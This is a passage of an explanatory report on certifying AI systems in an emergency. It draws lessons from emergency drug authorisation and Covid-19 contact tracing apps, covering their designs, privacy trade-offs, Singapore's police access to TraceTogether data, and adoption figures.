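# Certifying AI systems in an emergency: lessons from contact tracing apps and emergency drug authorisation

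## What is certification, and what does an emergency do to it?

Certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the developer, that a system meets stated requirements. People depend on such statements when they rely on a heart monitor or board an aircraft. The checks take time, and in an emergency governments want technology sooner. After the World Health Organization called Covid-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020, governments released contact tracing apps, which record nearby phones and warn users who were near someone infected. Regulators let doctors use new medicines, tests and vaccines under emergency authorisation, a time-limited permission to use a product before the normal evidence is complete. Governments would face similar pressure to use an artificial intelligence (AI) system early if it seemed likely to help in an outbreak or during an attack on a power grid.

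### Assurance, conformity assessment and certification

Assurance means gathering and reporting evidence that a system does what its developer claims and is safe enough for a stated use. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, divides this work into measuring, evaluating and communicating. A developer, a customer or an outside firm can do it. Conformity assessment is the procedure, in EU law and elsewhere, for showing that a product meets legal requirements before it is sold. In certification, which is narrower, an outside body reviews the evidence and attests to the conclusion.

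Suppose a firm wants to sell a heart monitor in Great Britain. Testing whether the monitor reads a heartbeat correctly, collecting clinical data and writing up the results are all assurance. British law sorts medical devices into classes by risk, and under the UK government's *Medical devices* guidance, a firm with a medium-risk or high-risk device must go to an approved body, an outside organisation authorised to assess it. The approved body reviews the clinical and scientific data, the manufacturing process and the firm's quality management system. The whole legal process, from classifying the device by risk to the decision, is called conformity assessment. If the monitor complies, the approved body issues a certificate, the only part of this process that counts as certification, and the firm can then put the UKCA mark on its product.

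A medical device can go through conformity assessment without anyone certifying it. The maker of a Class I device, the lowest risk class, needs no approved body unless the device is sterile or has a measuring function. Under UK government guidance, the maker checks the device against the law and writes a statement declaring that it complies.

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), draws these lines a little differently. It uses "conformity assessment" for the whole range of activities, including testing and inspection, whether or not a law requires them. It calls a maker's own statement a declaration and reserves "certification" for statements by a third party, someone who is independent of the maker and has no interest in using the product. A consultant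 whom the maker hires and controls counts as the maker. Regulators count as representatives of the users, so on a strict reading a drug approval is not a certification. The looser definition, any body other than the developer, includes regulators. It suits a comparison of medicines with AI better, because the question for both is whether someone outside the developer's control has examined the evidence.

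### Who certifies, and why people believe them

In the EU, notified bodies certify medical devices, as approved bodies do in Britain. For medicines, a regulator decides. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for "substantial evidence" that a drug is safe and works in its proposed use. This usually means at least two well-controlled final-stage trials, involving several hundred to 3,000 patients (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, 2015). An accreditation body, such as the UK's national accreditation service UKAS, checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial.

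These bodies need written requirements to certify against, whether in a statute, a technical standard or a specification. As the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". In early 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a UK government body, talked to experts in fields including aerospace, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and medical devices. It reported in *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) that certification was consistently among the last parts of a governance system to mature, after principles, standards and methods of assessment.

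Buyers and the public rely on certificates because they cannot do the checking themselves. According to Viscusi and Zeckhauser, the FDA decides which drugs reach the market because consumers lack the expertise to decide for themselves. An earlier CDEI report, *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), describes the same problem for AI and distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People may be harmed by a system they wrongly trust, or miss the benefits of one they wrongly mistrust. A good certificate helps people trust the systems that deserve it by summarising, in a form anyone can use, evidence that few could judge.

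Certificates also benefit officials. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a paper on aligning AI rules across countries, lists "political cover" among the benefits for regulators. This benefit deserves some suspicion, since officials most need cover when the evidence is weakest. CDEI also heard in interviews about the risk of false positives, where products that do not comply are certified. It warned that in a "race to the bottom" among certifiers, unfounded certificates would also damage trust in sound ones. Certification also assures less than many buyers suppose. ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity provides no legal guarantee by itself, that its validity depends on repeated checks, and that the issuer can suspend or withdraw it.

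### What an emergency changes

Declaring an emergency permits measures that people would not normally tolerate, as *Ethical and regulatory implications of the COVID-19 pandemic* points out, and in 2020 those measures included changes to the rules for approving medical devices. Historically, such powers have been meant to last only as long as the emergency, after which the old rules return.

The most obvious shortage in an emergency is evidence. According to *Fast Methods for Drug Approval*, a paper on preparing for pandemics, regulators can normally estimate a drug's average benefit and how widely that benefit varies, but in a pandemic the data may support neither estimate. Safety is even harder to assess, because trials are often small and short and the worst harms are rare. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a study that gives it to 3,000 people has roughly a three-in-four chance of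 recording no such death. More time would not solve this problem unless it also brought more patients.

An emergency also makes the harm of waiting visible to everyone. Asking for another trial delays a product in any year, but in a pandemic people fall ill and die during the delay. In *Pandemic Best Regulatory Practices*, written in the first months of Covid-19, Lumpkin and Lim (2020) asked medicine regulators to be flexible and decide urgently, but insisted that they keep up their core work of assessing risk and protecting the public. It is difficult for the same staff to do both at once. A shortage of certifiers can hold up a market even without an emergency. When the EU tightened its rules for medical devices, very few notified bodies had been designated, and a document published by the Council of the EU describes the bottlenecks that followed.

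The requirements may not exist yet either. This is already normal for AI. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026, legislators acknowledged that the technical standards for high-risk AI systems and the national arrangements for assessing conformity were late. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) shows how this affects a developer who wants to comply. It used a published assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, to assess an AI system that recognises emotions in faces, and concluded that the exercise could not replace the procedure the Act requires. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a well-known AI standard, could not replace it either, because that standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work, not whether a particular system is fit for use.

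Britain and the United States are no further along. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, but found that none of the existing certifications of competence in the field came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but disclosed neither the document nor the metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework may help officials who can see the metrics, but buyers cannot know what a pass means.

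Political pressure from ministers, companies and patients seems likely to influence certification decisions, but there is little research on it. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) searched for empirical studies since 1990 and found only fifteen. Ten of those mainly measured how fast the FDA decided, and few tested whether it decided well. The most consistent finding was that approvals closely follow the advice of the FDA's outside expert committees. There was more limited evidence that outside pressure affects timing. A study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, covering 1977 to 2000, linked media coverage and wealthy patient groups to shorter reviews, and found that elected officials mattered less. The evidence that pressure speeds up decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it changes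 them. In 2021, however, the FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against its committee's advice, and a congressional inquiry later criticised inappropriate collaboration between the agency and the manufacturer. All fifteen studies concern drug approval, where the regulator has long experience and statutory deadlines, and a new AI certifier would have less of both.

### The two errors

An authority deciding on a product can err by releasing something that fails or by withholding something that works. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, but writers on drug regulation disagree about which is which. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, use Type I for approving a bad product, while Viscusi and Zeckhauser use it for rejecting a good one, so it is safer to describe the errors in plain words.

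Regulators do not weigh the errors equally. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that the FDA worries far too much about approving harmful drugs and too little about holding back useful ones, partly because it wants to avoid blame. Patients injured by an approved drug can complain to a newspaper or a court, but those who die because a useful drug was not approved are rarely identified. Viscusi and Zeckhauser point to the cancer drug oxaliplatin, which the FDA approved in 2002, after at least 29 other countries had. Critics can fairly reply that a regulator's caution also gives companies a reason to run proper trials. The weight each error deserves can partly be calculated, and *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) treats it as a calculation.

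An emergency changes what officials are blamed for as well as what is at stake. When daily death counts are in the news, the public notices the people who die waiting for approval, and an official may come to fear delay more than a bad release. Depending on the case, this either corrects the usual bias towards caution or replaces it with a bias towards haste.

Hindsight is an unreliable way to identify either error. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* describes a 2005 study in which Carpenter and Ting argued that withdrawing a drug does not prove the approval was a mistake. If the approval process could not have detected the harm, and the regulator acted properly once it appeared, the regulator made no error. A certificate issued in a hurry can be judged the same way, by what the certifier could have known and what it did when it learned more.

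### Drugs, apps and AI systems

The pandemic is a useful comparison for AI because governments had to decide quickly about products that the public could not check, and researchers later measured some of the results. Two problems in drug regulation also apply to AI outside emergencies. First, harms often emerge after approval. Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that, of 548 new drugs the FDA approved between 1975 and 1999, 45 later acquired the agency's most serious warning label and 16 left the market. Second, doctors use drugs for purposes that nobody tested. From a 2001 survey of American office-based physicians, researchers estimated that there were 150 million such "off-label" uses across 160 drugs, 73 per cent of them with little or no scientific support. This second problem is more acute for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Center for Democracy and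 Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), notes that it is hard to foresee how people will use or misuse them.

The comparison with drugs weakens once a product is in use. The tablet a patient takes next year should match the one in the trial, but a developer can update an AI system the week after a certifier has examined it. The EU's AI Act tries to deal with this through the term "substantial modification", defined on the European Commission's *Article 3* page as a later change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Somebody still has to notice the change and judge its effects.

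Drugs and software also differ in how quickly a fault can reach many people. Doctors give a drug to one patient at a time, so they can learn from a bad reaction in one person before prescribing it to the next. A software fault is in every copy, and an update can deliver it to every user at once. Vaccines lie somewhere between, since health services gave them to millions within months, though still dose by dose. Software has the advantage that a developer running an AI system on its own servers can switch it off for everybody, while no one can take back an injection. The developer cannot do this if it has published the model for others to download and run.

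Contact tracing apps are more like AI in form than drugs are, because they are software, their makers can update them, and the same code runs on many phones. But a contact tracing app has one narrow job, which makes its purpose far easier to write down and test than that of a general-purpose model. Its benefit also depends on other people using it, which is not true of a painkiller or of most AI assistants.

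Measurement is another weak point. A vaccine trial can count infections and deaths, but the Center for Democracy and Technology reports that it is still very hard to build AI tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts do not agree on which risks matter most.

The most serious difference is that drug regulators in 2020 were making exceptions to existing rules. They knew which trials they would normally have required, and so what evidence they lacked. AI has no established standard of this kind. The Federation of American Scientists, in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), notes that cars, toys, aircraft and medicines all face independent checks, whereas AI safety claims rest on tests by developers or by assessors they choose. A government certifying an AI system in an emergency would have to set the normal standard and decide the exceptions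 to it at the same time.

What could a certifier credibly state about an AI system that a government wants to deploy before the usual evidence exists? During Covid-19, authorities kept some checks on contact tracing apps, medicines, tests and vaccines, and shortened or skipped others. Which of those checks would make the certifier's statement worth believing?

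## How did contact tracing apps work, and how did they protect privacy?

Contact tracing means finding the people an infected person has recently been near and asking them to get tested or stay at home. Health workers normally do this by interview. With Covid-19, about half of all transmission happened in the two or three days before the infected person felt ill, so tracers had very little time. Patients also could not name strangers who had sat near them on a bus. For these reasons, Troncoso, Payer and colleagues (2020) argued in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* that phones should support human tracers, not replace them. The paper describes DP-3T, a design by researchers at several European universities.

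### One warning, step by step

Many national apps ran on Exposure Notification, which Apple and Google built into their phone software and launched on 20 May 2020. The system was very similar to DP-3T. Suppose two strangers, Ana and Ben, sit near each other on a train. Both have the app, and Ana is about to fall ill.

Each phone generates a random key once a day and computes about 144 codes from it, one for every ten minutes. Anyone with the key can work out the codes, but nobody can work out the key from the codes. The phone broadcasts its current code about four times a second over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link that uses little battery. Ben's phone listens roughly every four minutes. When it picks up Ana's code, it stores the code with the time and the signal strength. Neither phone records a name or a place.

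A few days later Ana tests positive. The health authority gives her a one-time code that lets her report the result in the app. Without this check, according to *Digital contact tracing/notification for SARS-CoV-2* (Masel, Petrie and colleagues, 2023), a group could mix with voters likely to oppose it, then report false infections so that those voters would be in quarantine on election day. If Ana agrees, her phone uploads the daily keys for the days she was infectious. In Switzerland, health officials decided when that period began, according to *A Survey of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* (2020).

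The server sends these keys to every phone with the app. Ben's phone uses them to recompute all the codes that Ana's phone broadcast, searches its own log for these codes and finds a match.

Next the phone estimates the risk. It subtracts the power of the signal it received from the power at which Ana's phone sent it, and uses the difference, called attenuation, as a proxy for distance. The app receives the number of minutes for which attenuation was low (a strong signal), medium and high, and combines them into a score. Suppose an app counts low-attenuation minutes in full, medium ones at half and high ones at zero, and gives a warning at 15. If Ben spent ten minutes at low attenuation and eight at medium, he scores 14 and gets no warning. With two more minutes at medium, he would get a message telling him that he may have been exposed and what to do. Unless Ben contacted the health service,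 nobody else would know that he had received the message.

The health authority sets the threshold in the software, but choosing it is a medical judgement. Errors in the setting are hard to spot from outside. In the first release of the NHS app, used in England and Wales, a wrong setting held back warnings for about five weeks.

### Why signal strength measures distance badly

A radio signal weakens steadily as it travels through open space. Indoors, walls, furniture and people's bodies also absorb and reflect it, and bodies absorb Bluetooth signals well. A phone in the back pocket of someone a metre away can therefore seem further off than one held in the open across the room.

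Leith and Farrell (2020), in *Measurement-Based Evaluation Of Google/Apple Exposure Notification API For Proximity Detection*, tested the system on a commuter bus, one of the places where it should have been most useful. They seated volunteers with identical Google phones on a Dublin double-decker for 15 minutes at a time and collected readings for 60 pairs of positions. Attenuation rose as two phones moved from 0.5 to 1.5 metres apart, then stopped rising. It was about 75 decibels at both 1.5 and 3.5 metres, probably because the metal walls, floor and ceiling reflected the signal. Giving the same two phones to different people changed the reading by up to 10 decibels in either direction. In open space, a 10-decibel change corresponds to being roughly three times nearer or further away.

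Leith and Farrell applied the Swiss app's rule to pairs of phones that had all been within two metres of each other for at least 15 minutes, the kind of contact the apps were meant to detect. The rule would have triggered no warnings. A looser rule detected at most 5 per cent of the pairs, even with a threshold so generous that it would probably have caused false alarms outdoors.

The experiment was small, with one bus and one main model of phone. The test was also hard to pass because it lasted exactly 15 minutes, which left no margin under a rule requiring 15 minutes of contact, and phones that scan every four minutes get only about three readings in that time. But when Leith and Farrell cut the required duration to ten minutes, detection rose only to 8 per cent, so the lack of margin explains little of the failure.

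Better radio measurements would have solved only part of the problem, because even an accurate distance is a rough guide to the risk of infection. Masel and colleagues complain that developers put great effort into tuning Bluetooth settings to a two-metre rule, which rested on the belief that droplets carried the virus, and little into accounting for ventilation, masks or how infectious the other person was that day.

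### Matching on a server or on the phone

The steps above describe a decentralised design, in which each user's phone works out whether they were exposed. In a centralised design, a government server does this. Singapore's TraceTogether, released on 20 March 2020, was the first major app of this kind and used the BlueTrace protocol.

Users of TraceTogether registered with a phone number, and later also with a national identity or passport number. The health ministry's server gave each user a permanent identifier and encrypted it to make the temporary codes that the phones broadcast. Phones exchanged these codes and kept them for 25 days, much as in Exposure Notification. If Ana tested positive, however, she would upload the codes her phone had received, not the codes it had sent as in Exposure Notification, and under Singapore's Infectious Diseases Act she could not refuse. The server would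 decrypt Ben's code and look up his number, and a contact tracer would get in touch with him. UNDP, the United Nations development agency, describes BlueTrace as a blend of decentralised logging and centralised analysis.

The first NHS app also sent contact records to a central server, which selected the people to warn. It asked users for the first part of their postcode and let them report symptoms before they had a test result.

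A centralised server gives its operator a great deal of information. Troncoso and colleagues show that each upload reveals whom one infected person met and when, and that the operator can combine uploads to map a growing part of a country's social contacts. The map uses identifiers in place of names, but researchers have found it easy to match such maps to real people. The operator's secret keys are an even greater risk. *SpreadMeNot* (2020) notes that in PEPP-PT, a European centralised scheme, anyone who had those keys could track every registered user, infected or not. Both papers come from designers of rival systems, but both points hold regardless. Singapore wanted its ministry to have the information about who had met whom.

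In a decentralised design, the server receives random keys from people who have tested positive, but no record of whom they met. Someone watching the network could still guess that a phone uploading keys belonged to an infected person, so the DP-3T designers had every phone send dummy uploads at other times. They also advised the server's operator not to log internet addresses. They wanted users' privacy to be protected even if someone seized the server.

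The privacy risk is mainly to infected users, because their keys go to everybody. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020), a review of early proposals, concludes that DP-3T protects people who receive warnings better than people who have the disease. It cites the cryptographer Serge Vaudenay, who argued that decentralisation opens new ways to attack privacy. Suppose Ben alters his app to record the exact time it receives each code, and keeps a diary of the people he sees. Once Ana's keys are public, he can look up when he was near an infected person and check his diary to work out who it was. Troncoso and colleagues accept that this attack works. They think it mainly threatens people whom the attacker meets regularly but does not know well, such as a supermarket cashier or a fellow passenger on the morning bus, because friends would tell him anyway and he could not name a stranger.

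How much Ben could learn depends on how the phone makes its keys. In DP-3T's cheapest version each day's key is a one-way scramble, or hash, of the key before it:

SK(t) = H(SK(t−1))

One uploaded key therefore reveals every later code up to the moment of upload, so Ben can tell that he passed the same person at ten and at two. A second version uses an unrelated random number for each code, which breaks the link and lets Ana leave out times she wants to keep private, but phones must download far more data. At Germany's peak of 6,294 new cases a day in spring 2020, each phone would have downloaded 0.19 megabytes a day under the first version and 17.29 under the second. Apple and Google compromised by using a new random key each day. They also kept the received codes inside the operating system, where the app and its user could not read them, but someone who builds a separate receiver can still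 collect codes.

No warning system can remove this risk entirely. An attacker can register many accounts and use each for only a few minutes. If one of them receives a warning, the attacker learns roughly when the contact took place. Under any design, an infected user can also choose not to report the infection, and anyone with the right equipment can jam Bluetooth.

Both designs also allow false warnings. In a decentralised system, an attacker can record a stranger's code and replay it elsewhere on the same day. An attacker can also fit a powerful antenna to a phone so that distant people seem near, then get an infected person to report from that phone. In BlueTrace and similar systems, an infected user can cause a false warning without radio equipment by adding the target's code to their list of recorded codes before uploading it.

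### Location records and QR check-ins

Some governments tracked people's locations, alongside or instead of contact between phones. Israel had its internal security agency track citizens' phones to find contacts, but the locations were so imprecise that the authorities wrongly ordered many people into quarantine. India's Aarogya Setu app combined users' locations with the symptoms they reported to find outbreaks before test results revealed them, and added a random error to the locations for privacy. The DP-3T designers refused to collect location data, calling it highly sensitive and very hard to publish without exposing people.

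Check-in systems asked people to scan a printed QR code at the door of a restaurant or shop. If an infected person had been there, the authority could warn everyone who had checked in at around the same time. This covers a whole room, which suits an airborne virus better than a two-metre rule does, but it misses every meeting elsewhere. In Australia, state governments ran central registers, so officials could see which places people had visited, but not whom they had stood beside. A scan also doesn't prove that someone was there, because a photograph of the code can be scanned anywhere.

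Germany added an anonymous check-in to its Exposure Notification app. This version protected privacy best, but laws in most German states limited its use by requiring venues to collect visitors' identities.

### How the UK changed its design

In March 2020 NHSX, the unit responsible for technology in England's health service, commissioned a centralised app. A public trial began on the Isle of Wight on 5 May. The government first said that the data would stay within the NHS, but Matthew Gould, the head of NHSX, later said that other organisations, which he did not name, would have access. More than 150 British security and privacy experts warned that a hostile state, company or hacker could use the data to spy on citizens.

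The design was abandoned because Apple's software prevented two iPhones from detecting each other over ordinary Bluetooth while the app was running in the background. Two people with iPhones in their pockets could sit together for an hour without either phone recording it. Exposure Notification removed this restriction only for apps that accepted its conditions. Matching had to take place on the phone, the app could not use location, and Apple and Google would normally accept only one app per country.

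On 18 June the Health Secretary, Matt Hancock, conceded that Apple's restriction had stopped the app from working properly and announced a switch to the Apple and Google system. The government had by then spent £11.8 million. At the same briefing Dido Harding, who led the test and trace programme, said that neither version was reliable enough to determine who should isolate for two weeks. The UK had judged the new system's distance measurements inadequate and had to improve them after the switch. The new app launched across England and Wales on 24 September. An update in late October, developed partly with the Alan Turing Institute, made its distance estimates more accurate.

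Other governments found ways round the restriction. India could use ordinary Bluetooth because few Indians had iPhones. France and Australia eventually relied on check-ins. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge of Singapore's project, rejected Exposure Notification because it would not show contact tracers how, when or from whom a person had caught the virus. His government handed out small Bluetooth tokens and later wrote software that used nearby Android phones to pass codes between iPhones.

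Apple and Google kept their control after the apps were in use. In April 2021 they blocked an NHS app update that would have asked infected users to share the list of venues where they had checked in. The companies had promised that apps using their system would not share location data, and they made no exception for users who agreed. Masel and colleagues call this an abuse of power and argue that Apple could simply have let iPhones detect one another in the background, as it already did for iPhones and Android phones. Masel and colleagues had a stake in the matter, as one had worked on TraceTogether, another on Aarogya Setu and a third on an app that Apple rejected, and two held shares in a company that distributed an Exposure Notification app. Their account is detailed, but it gives only the developers' side. The companies' refusal also protected users from governments that might have kept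 asking for more data.

In practice, Apple and Google did part of a certifier's job by setting requirements for apps and rejecting those that did not comply. But they had also built the system the apps depended on, and they disclosed little about it. Leith and Farrell found that the software was closed and that its documentation did not state precisely how it calculated attenuation, so they had to rely on a separate analysis that deduced the formula. Google limited access to health authorities' apps and a list of approved testers, so outside researchers needed its permission to check what the system did.

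### Less data about users, less evidence about the app

An assessor judging a contact tracing app would want to know how many people it warned, how many of them turned out to be infected, and how many human tracers would have missed. The ministry in Singapore could answer all three questions because it held the records. It reported that more than 10 per cent of the close contacts identified by TraceTogether tested positive in quarantine. In April 2021 it said the system had led to the quarantine of at least 75 people whom manual tracing would probably not have found. The ministry also used the number of contacts per case to adjust its distancing rules.

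In a purely decentralised system, the records of warnings are spread across millions of phones. A user's phone contains a record that it warned him, and a laboratory has his test result, but nobody can link the two. The DP-3T designers chose this deliberately. They listed epidemiological research among the things their system was not meant to support, and argued that an emergency was the wrong time to combine "novel, untested technologies" with the collection of new scientific data.

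The argument has some force because, as the designers noted, sending extra data to researchers would invalidate the existing privacy and security analysis, so someone would have to redo it. But without that data, a government is asking millions of people to stay at home based on a score that it cannot check against infections. Masel and colleagues describe this as a lost opportunity. An app that recorded the details of each exposure and whether infection followed could have tuned its own threshold and shown when a new variant made people infectious earlier. Developers instead tuned their apps using experiments on radio signals and distance.

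Health authorities could have gathered some evidence with a modest loss of privacy. James Petrie, one of Masel's co-authors, proposed letting users who received a warning and later tested positive choose to send the health authority the key that had triggered the warning. This would have linked pairs of cases and helped tracers find gatherings where many people caught the virus. Apple rejected the proposal as a threat to privacy. Masel and colleagues conclude that privacy and effectiveness need not conflict and that people should decide for themselves what to share. Their argument is persuasive for this proposal, but a voluntary sample would have been biased towards people who trust the authorities, and each link between cases would have revealed part of the contact map that the apps were designed not to create.

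An app could also send its operator anonymous statistics, as the NHS app did, and researchers later used them to estimate how many infections it had prevented. Users' anonymity limited what these statistics could show, and in August 2021 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviews British official figures, asked the health department to publish more about their quality. Privacy requirements therefore need to be settled together with the evaluation plan, because once an app is on millions of phones, its operator can collect new data only by changing the promise it made to users.

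### TraceTogether and the police

Function creep is the use of data or a system beyond its original purpose. The risk was known in 2020. *Tracing app technology* (Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers on the ethics of these apps and classed 16 of them under government surveillance, a theme that included "surveillance creep". In Singapore, function creep happened within two months of the app's release.

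Balakrishnan and other officials had assured the public that the government would use TraceTogether data only for contact tracing. In May 2020, police investigating a murder tried to obtain a suspect's data but got nothing because he had not installed the app. The public did not know of the attempt. In October a member of the public asked whether the police could use the data, and in December a member of parliament submitted a question. The government took about three months to respond, partly because it was considering whether to exempt the data from police powers. On 4 January 2021 Desmond Tan, a minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament that the police could demand the data under the Criminal Procedure Code. Officials changed the app's privacy statement the same day.

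The police had acted within their powers, and no one had broken into the system. Balakrishnan pointed out that the code already applied to bank and phone records, and he accepted responsibility for the mistake. An assessor who examined only the encryption, the deletion of old records and the source code would have found nothing to warn users about, because the problem was a general law that overrode the minister's promise. To find it, the assessor would have had to ask who could legally compel the ministry to hand over the data. An app's design determined how much data such an order could yield. Police who demanded the server records of an Exposure Notification app would have received infected users' keys but no list of contacts.

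After protests, Parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime and required an officer of at least inspector's rank to request it. This did not restore the original promise. The opposition Workers' Party preferred no police use but supported the bill because it restricted that use, while the Progress Singapore Party opposed any use. In January 350 people asked the government to erase their data, and by April more than 1,100 had done so. These numbers are small in a country of 5.7 million, but they understate the reaction, since others deleted the app, left the token at home or switched off Bluetooth. People were also losing the option to stop using TraceTogether, as the government was making it the only way to check in at restaurants, shops and workplaces. In Hong Kong, opponents of the city's own app, LeaveHomeSafe, cited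 Singapore's reversal as a reason not to use it.

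## How many people used the apps?

TraceTogether kept gaining users after Singapore's government told Parliament that the police could demand its data. By September 2021 about 90 per cent of residents had registered the app or carried a token, up from 42 per cent a year earlier, according to Naous, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*. Most other governments reported much lower adoption, and many of their figures still overstated how much people used the apps, because "adoption" can mean anything from downloading an app once to using it to warn other people, which is the only use that can prevent infections.

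### Counting the NHS app's users

By December 2020 people had downloaded the NHS COVID-19 app more than 21 million times. *Public Adoption of and Trust in the NHS COVID-19 Contact Tracing App* equates this with 56 per cent of smartphone owners aged 16 and over, but cites research that put active use at 28 per cent. Downloads are a poor guide to use because some people never open an app and others delete it. *Technology, Privacy, and User Opinions of COVID-19 Mobile Apps for Contact Tracing* points out that Apple's store does not show how many times people have installed an app.

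*Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales* (Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues, 2023) gives better figures. It counts a user as active on any day when their phone sent anonymous data to the app's servers. In December 2020 there were about 13.5 million active users, or 29 per cent of people over 16, the age group eligible to use the app. The number peaked at 18 million (38 per cent) in early July 2021, after the government required visitors to some venues to leave their details, which the app made easy. It then fell during what the press called the "pingdemic", when rising infections triggered huge numbers of warnings, and was 14.6 million (31 per cent) by the app's first anniversary in September.

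Between 71 and 88 per cent of active users had Bluetooth tracing switched on, and the share mostly declined over the year. By the anniversary, 10.6 million phones, equivalent to 22 per cent of the eligible population, could record a contact. Naous and colleagues put the NHS app at 40 per cent for the same month. They almost certainly counted 26.8 million downloads as users, and they divided by the population of the whole UK, although the app served only England and Wales.

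Users then had to report a positive test and agree to warn their contacts. They reported about 2.1 million positive results in the first year, but Kendall and colleagues estimate that only 40 to 55 per cent of these users agreed to send warnings.

### Comparing countries

The fairest way to compare countries is by active users as a share of the whole population, but few governments published that figure. In *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app*, Sun, Shaw and colleagues (2022) searched for data on the apps of 47 countries and states. They found sources with direct access to usage data for only eight. Only four of those, plus Canada, gave both downloads and active users. The table adds Finland, using data from *Evaluation of the Finnish Exposure Notification App “Koronavilkku”* (Kitowska, Pihlajamäki and colleagues, 2026).

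| Country | Downloads, % of population | Active users, % of population | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | not given | 45 (peak) | spring 2021 |
| UK | 31 | 24 | October to December 2020 |
| Switzerland | 27 | 19 | July to September 2020 |
| Netherlands | 29 | 10–16 | October 2020 to May 2021 |
| New Zealand | 60 | 13 | May 2020 to July 2021 |
| Canada | 17 | 8 | March 2021 (active users) |

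New Zealand had by far the most downloads relative to its population, but only about one in five led to active use. Even the active-user figures are only roughly comparable, because the Finnish figure is the number of phones that had contacted the server within 24 hours, the Canadian figure is a monthly average, and the periods fall in different waves of the pandemic.

Singapore is missing from the table because its 90 per cent figure counts registrations and tokens. Early on, when joining was voluntary, about 20 per cent of the population had downloaded TraceTogether and 16 per cent were active users, according to *Contact tracing apps for the COVID-19 pandemic*. The government later promised to relax some restrictions once adoption reached 70 per cent, and eventually made TraceTogether the only way to check in at public places. Masel and colleagues write that voluntary adoption passed 90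 per cent before the check-in rule, but also that near-universal adoption came only after it. People may have signed up because they knew the rule was coming. In India, adoption rose steeply once the government required smartphone owners to have Aarogya Setu in order to move freely in public.

French figures are the hardest to interpret. The first app, StopCovid, had 1.9 million downloads in three weeks, but 460,000 people deleted it in the same period. *Considerations for the Design and Implementation of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* puts French use at 3.6 per cent in March 2021. Downloads of the relaunched app, TousAntiCovid, equalled 38 per cent of the population by July and 47 per cent by September. Naous and colleagues attribute this success to added features, including a digital Covid certificate. The download totals include people who installed the app only to carry a certificate,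 whether or not their phones were tracing contacts.

Germany's app also gained users as the government added functions, from 21 per cent of the population in September 2020 to 39 per cent a year later. According to *Factors Associated With Using the COVID-19 Mobile Contact-Tracing App*, the Dutch health ministry chose not to add such functions to its tracing app, soon stopped promoting it and put Covid certificates in a separate app.

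### Why adoption has to be squared

The app can detect a contact only if both people are using it. If eligible people mix at random and 22 per cent of them have tracing on, the app covers 0.22 × 0.22, or about 5 per cent, of the contacts between them. If only 40 to 55 per cent of infected users agree to send warnings, the share of contacts that can lead to a warning falls to between 1.9 and 2.7 per cent.

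An app can record a contact only if both people use it, so doubling adoption quadruples the number of contacts covered. This helps to explain why early planners wanted high adoption. Modelling at the University of Oxford suggested that an app could stop the epidemic if about 56 per cent of the population used it. The public debate settled on 60 per cent as a threshold, although the modelling also suggested that lower adoption would help. If people mix at random, even 60 per cent adoption leaves 64 per cent of contacts uncovered.

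Masel and colleagues extend the sum to every step needed to stop an infection:

1. The infected person has the app.
2. The contact has it too.
3. The phones judge the contact to be risky.
4. The infected person gets a positive test result in time.
5. The result quickly triggers a warning.
6. The contact changes their behaviour enough to avoid infecting anyone else.

If each of the six steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the app cuts transmission by 26 per cent (0.8⁶). If each succeeds 40 per cent of the time, it cuts transmission by only 0.4 per cent.

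The same calculation shows that judging an app by adoption alone can be misleading. If 80 per cent of people have the app but each of the other four steps works 40 per cent of the time, transmission falls by 1.6 per cent. It falls by more, 2 per cent, if only 22 per cent of people have the app but each of the other steps works 80 per cent of the time.

Finland had the highest active use in the table but did badly at the fifth step. Health workers had to issue a code before an infected user could warn anyone, and for most of the app's life they did so by hand. Kitowska and colleagues analysed a survey from April 2022 in which nearly 70 per cent of the 881 users who reported a positive test said they had never received a code. Of those who received one, 79 per cent entered it, so only about a quarter of infected users sent a warning. By then many people tested themselves at home and did not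 qualify for a code, so the survey probably makes the app's record look worse than it was in 2020.

Masel and colleagues argue that Apple and Google could have nearly eliminated the first two failures by having every phone exchange Bluetooth codes by default. Users would still have decided whether to report an infection or act on a warning. The companies instead required people to opt in, and Masel and colleagues suspect that they feared damage to their brands more than they valued a better result. Turning the exchange on by default might have alarmed people who already distrusted the apps.

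### When users know one another

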